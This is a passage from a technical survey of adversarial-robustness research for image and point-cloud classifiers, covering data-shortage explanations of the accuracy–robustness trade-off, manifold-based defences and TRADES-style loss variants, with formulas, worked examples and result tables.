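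Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, whose true value is 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the learner picks the shortest, $(0, 0, 1)$, whose first weight is wrong by 1. Suppose we then add an altered copy of the input, $(1, 1, 0)$. Its true value is also 1, so the alteration should not change the output. The shortest weight vector that fits both inputs is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. The error in the first weight has fallen to ½, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by ½.

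Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in the data. If the first two features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 9 = 2.5$$

If both variances had been 1, it would have fallen to 0.5. One more independent example would determine the remaining weight and remove the error, so the loss of accuracy comes from the small sample and the learner's bias toward short weight vectors.

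Their remedy, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary predictor on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust predictor on both sets. In the example, this second step finds the weights that satisfy the same constraints but give predictions as close as possible to the ordinary predictor's on typical inputs. The result is $(0.9, 0.1, 1)$, with an error of only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, self-training never does worse than the ordinary predictor on unaltered inputs and has no additional error on altered ones.

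They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, a wide network and 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
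| Stability term only on the unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Self-training improves both kinds of accuracy, as expected if the sample were the problem. But the theorem's guarantee for linear regression doesn't carry over, since TRADES with self-training is still 5.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary training. The last row shows the effect of applying a separate stability term to unlabelled images, which doesn't require guessing their labels. This added little robustness, and clean accuracy was slightly below that of TRADES, so the guessed labels seem to protect accuracy.

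If clean accuracy drops because there are too few training images, the drop should shrink as the sample grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, but Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the drop first grows with the sample and then shrinks to zero, while for strong attacks it never disappears. CIFAR-10 is too small to show what happens as the sample keeps growing.

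### How much data robustness can require

Prach and Lampert proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that the shortage can be extreme. In their construction, every feature except the last is $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary unknown rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. Reading its sign gives 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can set it to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which would give it 100% robust accuracy.

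For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of the large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, so the learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%. So even when a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, the available data may be insufficient to learn the robust one.

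Real images surely have more regular rules than this. Still, Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks whose output can't change faster than their input, which makes them provably robust. Robust accuracy rose reliably with the size of the training set. They also found that images can be classified accurately using only directions in which they barely vary. A robust classifier can't use those directions, so it has to learn a harder problem from the same images.

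The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model with "hard" inputs, whose useful feature is smaller than the perturbation limit. In this model, adding more hard inputs to the training set raises clean accuracy on them but lowers robust accuracy, because the network learns to use a feature that an attacker can reverse.

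### A different definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, put the blame on what training asks for. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true class probabilities at $x$, and $p(x)$ the network's. Adversarial training in effect minimises the first of these quantities, and Pang and colleagues propose the second, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE):

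$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E} \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big), \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E} \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x') \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

SCORE differs only in comparing the network's output at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$ instead of those at $x$. Suppose the true probability of "frog" is 0.9 for an image and 0.7 for a slightly blurrier version within the limit. A network that outputs exactly these values has a loss of 0.116 at the second image under the usual definition, and zero under SCORE. The usual definition therefore penalises a network for outputting the true probabilities, and pushes its outputs to vary too little.

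Nobody knows $p^*$ for real images, so SCORE can't serve directly as a training loss. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance $D$, which obeys the triangle inequality. Then

$$\big| R^{D}_{\text{adv}} - C \big| \le R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}} \le R^{D}_{\text{adv}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E} \max_{x'} D\big(p^*(x), p^*(x')\big)$$

where $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the limit. Reducing the usual robust error at first brings down the upper bound on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower bound, so the network becomes too smooth. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for why robust networks overfit. True distances worked poorly in training, so they used the squared error between the probabilities.

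Replacing the KL divergence with squared error in TRADES raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.50%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%. On a larger network trained with a million generated images, the same change with $\beta = 4$ gave 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for the published baseline. Part of that gain comes from the lower weight $\beta$. When both runs used squared error, reducing $\beta$ from 6 to 3 added two points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

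These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence about the definition. The new loss still compares outputs at $x'$ with a target from $x$, so it favours constant outputs, as the old one did. The two definitions also differ only where the true probabilities change within the limit. If a change of 8/255 leaves a clear photograph of a frog just as clearly a frog, $C$ is close to zero, and a faulty definition can't explain a drop of several points in accuracy. Pang and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off to remain when data are limited.

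### Training procedure and the balance of evidence

Some of the loss may come from the way training adjusts the weights. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) used adversarial training to adapt image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Updating only the parameters with the largest gradients, 3.6% of the total in one network, gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them, under each of four attacks. Full training could in principle have found the same weights, so the limit came from the training procedure rather than the network's capacity. However, updating fewer parameters may have helped by reducing overfitting, which would again suggest the training sample as a cause.

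A shortage of data is the best-supported explanation for the trade-off on CIFAR-10. The evidence includes the gap Yang and colleagues found between training and test images, the gains from self-training, and Prach and Lampert's experiments. Raghunathan and colleagues' example shows how a shortage of data can cause the trade-off even when the distribution doesn't force it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some distributions do force it, and the work on fragile features makes this plausible for images but does not establish it. The distances Yang and colleagues measured are evidence against the crudest version of this explanation, in which images of different classes are so close that their allowed perturbations overlap. Pang and colleagues' argument supports the view that the definition of robustness contributes to the trade-off for ambiguous images, but their experiments, like those of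 Wang and colleagues, mainly show that better training can recover some of the lost accuracy.

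## 2019 to 2026: methods that model the data manifold directly

The random corners in Jin and Rinard's revised method point mostly away from the data manifold, because the method does not model where the manifold lies. Other researchers have tried to describe the manifold with generative models, flat approximations or graphs, and have used these descriptions to build perturbations and penalties.

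### On and off the manifold

An on-manifold change turns one realistic input into another. In a picture of a handwritten 8, it might thicken a stroke or shorten the tail. An off-manifold change, such as adding faint specks across the blank background, produces an image that would never occur in the data. An ordinary attack can make either kind of change, since it limits only the size.

To study the two kinds separately, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A differentiable program draws each image from a latent code $z$, a short list of numbers that includes the settings of these transformations. For real images they trained a generative model for each class, with an encoder that compresses an image into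 a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. An on-manifold attack then changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\big)$$

The result counts as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable. A separate decoder for each class is meant to ensure this.

Stutz and colleagues first checked where ordinary adversarial examples lie. For each one, they searched for the closest image that the letter-drawing program could produce with the same font and letter. This was nearly always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold at almost a right angle. Random perturbations would also leave it at a similar angle, because the images have 784 pixels and the transformations have only six parameters.

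Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except on adversarially trained networks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new inputs.

This limits how far training can separate stability from accuracy. A realistic altered image that keeps its label could have been in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error as well as a failure of stability. No test images lie off the manifold, so clean accuracy doesn't depend on what the network does there, and that is where a separate stability term has the most to add.

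"Essentially generalisation" is a bit too strong, because accuracy is an average and an attacker looks for the worst point nearby. Suppose the manifold is a line of length 1 with inputs spread evenly along it, and a classifier is wrong on 100 evenly spaced stretches, each 0.0001 long. Its test error is 1%, but every input is within about 0.005 of a mistake, so an on-manifold attack that can move inputs that far always succeeds.

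Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on on-manifold adversarial examples. When the manifold was known, this reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images. When the manifold was learned, the benefit depended on how good the decoder was. It was smaller on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. It also shrank on photographs of faces, where most of the decoded attacks didn't look realistic. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a few reliable directions helped more than a poor model of the whole manifold, since replacing the decoder with the six known transformations restored the benefit.

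Ordinary adversarial training could match the accuracy of ordinary training on the letters, but only with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images. This fits the view that a shortage of data causes much of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Training on both kinds of change

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applied the same distinction to photographs. Lin, Lau and colleagues took about 77,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes and trained the image generator StyleGAN on the training portion. For each photograph, they found the latent code $w$ whose generated image $g(w)$ looked most similar, and replaced the photograph with that image. The manifold of the new dataset is known exactly, but only because they changed the images to fit it.

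Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the losses from two attacks on each image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(g(w) + \delta), y\big) \; + \; \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(g(w + \lambda)), y\big)$$

The pixel limit $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and the latent limit $\eta$ is 0.02. Both parts use the label. A second version follows TRADES instead, with one accuracy term for the clean image and two stability terms, one for each kind of change. These are the results for a ResNet-50 under 50-step attacks:

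| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial training, pixels only | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Adversarial training, on-manifold only | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |
| TRADES, pixels only | 69.88% | 46.06% | 8.92% |
| TRADES, both | 73.17% | 42.57% | 26.82% |

On-manifold training improves clean accuracy, as Stutz and colleagues found, but gives almost no protection against pixel attacks, and pixel training gives little protection against on-manifold attacks. Adding the on-manifold term to TRADES recovers 3.3 points of clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under the pixel attack by 3.5 points, so it doesn't remove the trade-off between the two.

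The on-manifold term also helped against some attacks the network had not trained on. It raised accuracy from 18.14% with TRADES alone to 30.64% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and from 46.36% to 55.09% under a Euclidean attack. It made almost no difference under an attack that adds snow.

The on-manifold attack passes through the generator, so it is properly adapted to the defence. Lin and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, so the pixel figures are probably a few points too high, but most differences between training methods are too large for this to matter.

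They also tested the networks on the original photographs, which don't lie exactly on StyleGAN's manifold. Dual training had 74.72% clean accuracy and 34.63% accuracy under the pixel attack, compared with 71.08% and 37.32% for pixel-only adversarial training. The benefits therefore persist when the manifold is moderately inaccurate. The experiment doesn't show whether replacing the photographs was worthwhile, because none of these networks trained on real ones.

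### Gradients that point off the manifold

A network's predictions on the manifold don't determine its predictions elsewhere. Adding a function that is zero on the manifold doesn't change training loss or test accuracy, but it can make the network much easier to attack. Li, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (2020) that a robust classifier's gradient should therefore lie in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at the input. A small step off the manifold would then hardly change the output. They use the term "gradient leaking" for when most of the gradient points off the manifold.

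They approximate the manifold by a single flat subspace, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which the training images vary most, in descending order. The share of a gradient $g$ that lies in the first $d$ directions is

$$\alpha_d = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (g \cdot v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

On CIFAR-10, the 300 main directions of the data contain 96.85% of the variation in the images but only 4.0% of the squared length of an ordinarily trained DenseNet's gradient. A random direction would have 9.8% of its squared length there, so the gradient lies less along these directions than chance would predict. This pattern developed during training: the gradient's share was highest after the first epoch and then fell, presumably as the network learned to use finer details.

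Li and colleagues correct this by changing the training images, without adding a penalty to the loss. They keep the first $d$ components of each image, remove the rest, and fill the next ten directions with random noise ten times as large as the natural variation there. Because the noise is unrelated to the label, the network learns to ignore those directions. At test time, the network receives unaltered images.

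They measured robustness by the average Euclidean size of the smallest change that an optimisation-based attack needed to fool a DenseNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gradient in first 300 directions | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.08% | 4.0% | 0.090 |
| 800 directions kept, plus noise | 91.18% | 46.0% | 0.208 |
| 300 directions kept, plus noise | 83.47% | 94.2% | 0.308 |
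| TRADES | 78.78% | 41.6% | 0.664 |

The method more than triples the change an attacker needs, but TRADES does far better even though less than half of its gradient lies in the subspace. Controlling the gradient's direction evidently isn't enough. Li and colleagues suggest this is because their method doesn't address attacks along the manifold and because PCA only roughly approximates it. A flat 300-dimensional subspace must also contain many images that look nothing like photographs, so keeping the gradient inside it still leaves an attacker many possible changes to try.

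They got better results by combining the projection with a different training loss, which pulls the last hidden layer towards a fixed target for each class. With 300 directions kept and a limit of 8/255, this network had 87.9% clean accuracy and 43.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. With 50 steps, the latter fell to 29.2%, while an adversarially trained network fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. The large drop suggests the attack had not converged, and a stronger one such as AutoAttack might well have lowered the network's accuracy below 29.2%.

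### Constraining the steepest slope

The manifold regulariser of Belkin and colleagues controls only the average squared slope along the manifold. Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, limit the steepest slope instead:

$$\min_{\theta,\, \rho} \; \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)] \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \|\nabla_{\mathcal{M}} f_\theta(z)\|^2 \le \rho \;\text{ for almost every } z \text{ on } \mathcal{M}$$

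Accuracy is now a requirement, set by a target loss $\tau$, and training optimises stability. Other researchers have written the TRADES trade-off in a similar form.

There is one slope constraint for every point on the manifold, which is too many to handle directly. The standard remedy is to give each constraint a multiplier that grows while the constraint is hard to satisfy. This turns the problem into minimising

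$$\mu \big( \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)] - \tau \big) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\lambda(z)\, s(z)\big]$$

where $s(z)$ is the squared slope along the manifold at $z$, the second average runs over the data, and the weights $\lambda(z)$ average to 1. If all the weights are equal, the second part is the original manifold regulariser. Cerviño and colleagues estimate it from samples with a graph Laplacian in which each point has its own weight. Training repeats three steps:

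1. Move the network's weights a small distance down the gradient of the whole expression.
2. Raise $\mu$ if the loss on the labels is above $\tau$, and lower it otherwise.
3. Raise $\lambda$ at each training point in proportion to the squared slope there, then adjust the values so that they again average to 1.

For example, suppose the squared slopes at three points are 1, 1 and 7, and the weights start at 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.7, and subtracting 0.3 from each brings the average back to 1. The steep point's share of the penalty rises from 78% to 86%, and it keeps rising until the network flattens the slope there.

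They also test how both methods cope with a poor estimate of the manifold, using two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, with one labelled and 200 unlabelled points in each. When the graph's kernel is narrow, the moons stay separate, and both the original regulariser and the constrained method classify every point correctly. Widening the kernel adds false links between the moons. With two such links, the original regulariser misclassified some points because it smooths the function across those links. The constrained method made no errors with 217 false links but failed with 251. It can place the change in output at the widest gap between the moons, where the slope is smallest.

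The method predicted the motion of a small drone with an error of 0.00237, compared with 0.00625 for the original regulariser and 0.00666 for ordinary training. In a simulated navigation task, it reached the goal from 94 of 100 starting points, compared with 77 for the original regulariser and 85 for ordinary training. Both experiments were small (the drone test used a single unseen flight), and neither involved an adversarial attack.

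The method would need changes before it could protect an image classifier. It estimates each slope from neighbouring data points, which CIFAR-10 mostly lacks, and it does not constrain slopes off the manifold. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained this way could be very smooth on the manifold and still have almost no robustness to pixel attacks.

### Manifold estimates inside the classifier

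In the methods described so far, the manifold estimate affects only training. If the classifier also uses it on new inputs, an attacker can target the estimate too.

Li, Yin and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (2025), place an autoencoder $M$ in front of the classifier $F$. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, here on clean images, and the hope is that it will pull an attacked image back towards the manifold. Adversarial training then uses the combined network:

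$$\min_{\theta_F} \; L\big(F(M(x')), y\big), \qquad x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F(M(x + \delta)), y\big)$$

There is also a version for TRADES. Neither version adds a penalty. These are the results for adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker computed the changes on a separate ResNet-34:

| | Clean | One-step | PGD | AutoAttack | Transferred AutoAttack |
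|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without autoencoder | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% | 61.94% |
| With autoencoder | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% | 63.96% |

An apparent gain of 34 points under AutoAttack shrinks to two under an attack transferred from another network. With the autoencoder, a one-step attack does more damage than PGD, and the transferred attack does far more damage than running AutoAttack directly. Athalye and colleagues listed both as warning signs. The true robust accuracy is at most 63.96%, the accuracy under the transferred attack.

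Li and colleagues explain that the defence works only while the attacker doesn't know about the autoencoder, and that an attack on the autoencoder and classifier together would greatly weaken it. They propose training many autoencoders as decoys and replacing the chosen one if an attacker discovers it. But they also say that a replacement works without retraining the classifier. If the autoencoders are that interchangeable, an attacker could probably train a substitute too. The AutoAttack figures therefore depend more on the autoencoder being secret than on the defence being robust, and the proper test would be to attack both parts together.

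The autoencoder is also unlikely to model the manifold. The CIFAR-10 version has three convolutional layers with three small filters each, or about 250 parameters. No layer compresses the image, so nothing forces the output onto a lower-dimensional surface.

*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) uses 3D point clouds, each representing an object by 2,048 points on its surface. The manifold in this method is the surface of the individual object, rather than the set of all realistic inputs. A surface has only two dimensions, so 2,048 points cover it far better than 50,000 photographs cover the manifold of natural images.

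They link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and use the graph to compute 17 features per point, which describe local curvature and how the points are spread at several scales. The classifier receives these features $\Phi(X)$ along with the coordinates $X$. During training they make a second copy $X'$ with a small random rotation and some noise, and add the following penalty to the cross-entropy:

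$$\lambda \, \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\|\Phi(X) - \Phi(X')\|^2 + c}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the outputs for the two copies, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is largest when the output changes a lot while the estimated surface barely changes. It uses neither the label nor a search for a harmful perturbation.

They tested five classifiers on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed shapes in 40 classes. The averages in this table cover eight attacks, including PGD, the removal of important points and the addition of new ones. The last two columns compare 20-step PGD on the network itself with PGD computed on other networks:

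| Classifier | Ordinary, average | Adversarial training, average | New method, average | New method, PGD | New method, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.90% | 44.21% | 53.09% | 32.82% | 23.10% |
| PointNet++ | 42.59% | 49.05% | 69.88% | 61.79% | 47.53% |
| DGCNN | 45.62% | 65.95% | 65.67% | 50.20% | 47.16% |
| CurveNet | 66.21% | 71.47% | 74.08% | 69.45% | 66.00% |
| PointMLP | 42.90% | 56.60% | 72.58% | 55.83% | 50.89% |

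The method beats adversarial training on four of the five classifiers and takes about half as long. But the comparison favours the method, because the adversarial training used only Euclidean attacks, and several of the test attacks limit the largest change to any coordinate.

The attacks also look too weak. For all five classifiers, the transferred attack does more damage than PGD run directly on the network. Unless the transferred attack could make larger changes, PGD must have missed many harmful perturbations. The transferred attack is also stronger on three of the five ordinary networks, so the problem isn't confined to the new method. Alonso and colleagues didn't test an attack designed around the graph features. That is a serious gap, given how earlier defences based on random perturbations fared.

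On ScanObjectNN, where the shapes come from real scans with clutter and missing parts, the average gain over ordinary training falls from 20 points to 9. This may be partly because the method estimates the surface less accurately, although the dataset is harder for every method.

An attacker can also spoil the estimate by adding 100 well-placed points, which create false patches of surface and alter the graph features. On ScanObjectNN, a DGCNN trained with the penalty alone had 36.88% accuracy under this attack. One that also used the graph features had 7.49%, compared with 32.13% for the ordinary network.

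## 2020 to 2026: objectives that rework the two terms

Since 2020, many researchers have kept the two-part loss of TRADES and its search for pixel perturbations, but changed how the two terms work. Some object that TRADES treats right and wrong answers alike, pushes decision boundaries further away than necessary, or lets the perturbed output make the clean one worse. Others object to the fixed weight between the terms, or to using a single network for both accuracy and stability.

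Most of the reported improvements are small. Weight decay and similar settings can change robust accuracy by about five points, so a new loss needs to be compared with a baseline that uses the same network and data, and both need testing with AutoAttack.

### Right and wrong answers

The TRADES stability term has the same weight for an image the network gets right as for one it gets wrong. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, started from the observation that an adversarial example is only defined for an image that the network classifies correctly to begin with. Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), minimises

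$$-\log p_y(x') \; - \; \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) \; + \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The first two parts compare the output for the perturbed image with the label. One is ordinary cross-entropy, and the other penalises the wrong class with the highest probability. The last part is the TRADES stability term multiplied by one minus the probability that the network gives the right class on the clean image. The term keeps 5% of its weight if the right class has a probability of 0.95, and 90% if it has a probability of 0.1.

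In MART, the stability term is useful on misclassified images because MART has no label term for the clean image. The stability term ties the clean output to a perturbed output that the label is correcting, so it helps pass the correction on to the clean output. In TRADES, the correction starts from the clean image instead. Making a wrong answer more stable doesn't help in itself, and *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (Dong, 2023) argues that pulling together the outputs for two misclassified images may even be harmful.

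A drawback of MART is that it no longer separates accuracy from stability. Its loss on the perturbed image uses the label, and the network learns the clean image's label only indirectly, which may be why MART networks have low clean accuracy.

MART was much less robust than first reported. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of a MART network that also used unlabelled images from the reported 65.04% to 56.29%, a drop of almost nine points, compared with 3.4 points for the original TRADES network.

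Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained both methods with the same code and averaged three runs of each:

| Data and network | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | MART: clean | MART: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.67% | 47.62% | 77.93% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.35% | 51.88% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.39% | 24.51% | 49.83% | 25.00% |
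| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.51% | 27.71% | 56.84% | 27.97% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.75% | 16.60% | 39.70% | 17.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 51.14% | 20.02% | 45.57% | 21.07% |

Under 100-step PGD, MART beats TRADES in all six cases by about one point. Under AutoAttack, it loses by about one point on CIFAR-10 and wins by 0.3 to 1.1 points on the other two datasets. Its clean accuracy is lower in every case, by up to seven points. MART therefore seems better suited to PGD than to attacks in general, and it isn't a clear improvement on TRADES.

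Other papers respond to the same fault differently. Dong replaces the clean image in the comparison with an "inverse" adversarial example, a version of the image moved towards a region where the network is confident of the right class. *A3T* changes how the search perturbs images that the network already misclassifies, on the grounds that attacking them makes them even harder to classify and causes overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, which is separate from MART despite the similar title, applies more of the penalty to less robust images, and derives this weighting from an upper bound on boundary error.

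### Margins wider than necessary

A network only has to keep its decision boundary just outside the perturbation limit. With a limit of 8/255, moving the boundary from 9/255 to 20/255 away from an image adds nothing to measured robust accuracy, but it could put images of another class on the wrong side. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, proposed helper-based adversarial training (HAT) to prevent this. It adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

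$$-\log p_y(x) \; + \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x + r)\big) \; - \; \gamma \log p_{\tilde{y}}(x + 2r)$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation from the search, and $x + 2r$ is the helper example, which is twice as far from $x$ in the same direction. The helper's label $\tilde{y}$ is the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts for $x + r$. Suppose $x$ is a frog, and the ordinary network classifies $x + r$ as a truck. The stability term then trains the new network to predict "frog" up to 8/255, and the helper term trains it to predict "truck" at 16/255, so the boundary should end up between the two.

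To a person, the helper still looks like a frog. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes were about 54/255 apart, so no real truck is within 16/255 of a frog. The helper's label can still be useful if the ordinary network relies on fragile patterns that predict the class. Training on the helper then leads the robust network to ignore these patterns when they are weak enough for an attacker to have produced them, and to use them when they are stronger. This would improve clean accuracy, but it would probably make the network less robust to changes slightly larger than 8/255, which standard tests don't measure.

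Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without reducing robustness. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, HAT's published results are 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for Wang, Ye and colleagues' TRADES network. The 0.8-point difference in robustness means little because the two networks come from different code.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds that adversarial training widens margins too much along adversarial directions, and uses a teacher network to moderate them. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) obtained helper examples with almost no additional computation. Existing remedies for overfitting tend to reduce clean accuracy, and adding the helper examples to these remedies recovered some of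 it without lowering robust accuracy.

### Which output moves

In TRADES, the stability term pulls the clean output towards the perturbed one as well as the reverse. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, worked out how hard the KL divergence pulls on each side. Let $z$ and $p$ be the scores and probabilities for the clean image, and $z'$ and $p'$ those for the perturbed one. The gradients are

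$$\frac{\partial \, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = p'_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j \, p_k \big[ (z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k) \big]$$

The gradient on the perturbed side depends on the difference between the clean and perturbed probabilities, and is the same as the gradient of cross-entropy with the clean output as a fixed target. The gradient on the clean side depends on how much the perturbation changes the gaps between class scores, with each pair of classes weighted by the product of their clean probabilities.

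Take an image with a clean output of (0.9, 0.1) and a perturbed output of (0.6, 0.4), where the first class is right. On the perturbed side, the gradient for the right class's score is −0.3, so training raises that score. On the clean side it is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (2.197 - 0.405) = 0.161$$

so training lowers the right class's score there. The accuracy term pushes the same score up, but with a gradient of only −0.1. With $\beta = 6$ the stability term's pull is $6 \times 0.161 = 0.97$, almost ten times as strong. Any $\beta$ above about 0.6 would make the clean score fall if the scores could move independently. In a real network both outputs depend on the same weights, so raising the perturbed score usually raises the clean one too, and the net effect is much smaller.

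In 2024, Futa Waseda and colleagues traced part of the loss of accuracy to a conflict between the gradients for classification and for stability. To reduce this conflict, their asymmetric method compares the network's internal representations of the clean and perturbed images but treats the clean one as a constant, so the stability term sends no gradient through it. Virtual adversarial training treated the clean output the same way. A small additional layer transforms the perturbed representation before the comparison, so the two don't have to be identical. The method also keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed images because their internal values have different distributions.

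Cui and colleagues kept the pull on the clean side and strengthened the other. They first proved that the KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses, a weighted squared error that acts only on the clean scores and a cross-entropy that acts only on the perturbed ones. They then made two changes, which give the improved KL loss:

$$a \sum_{j,k} \bar{p}_j \, \bar{p}_k \big[ (z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k) \big]^2 \; - \; b \sum_j p_j \log p'_j$$

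The squared error now acts on both sides. In the example, with the original weights, this would increase the pull on the perturbed score from 0.30 to 0.46 and leave the pull on the clean score unchanged. Cui and colleagues call their change "breaking" an asymmetry, while Waseda and colleagues introduce one, but both changes increase the perturbed output's share of the movement.

The other change is to the weights, which use $\bar{p}$, the network's average output over all images of the same class, instead of its output for the individual image. Suppose the network gives a frog image the probabilities 0.05 for frog, 0.05 for cat and 0.90 for truck. With these as weights, the pair "cat and truck" counts as much as "frog and truck", and "frog and cat" hardly counts. If the average output for frog images is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two pairs that include "frog" have the largest weights. Computing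 the average requires labels, so the stability term can no longer be computed without them.

Cui and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, using WRN-34-10. Their baseline was an improved TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training (adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP) and gradually raises the perturbation limit:

| Stability term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
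|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Equivalent two-part loss | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error acts on both sides | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| The same, with class averages as weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The second row's small differences from the first are probably noise, so it confirms the equivalence. Letting the squared error act on both sides adds only 0.2 points to each figure. Nearly all the improvement comes from the class averages, so this experiment gives little evidence that the pull on the clean output is a major problem. It doesn't test Waseda and colleagues' stronger remedy, which removes that pull altogether.

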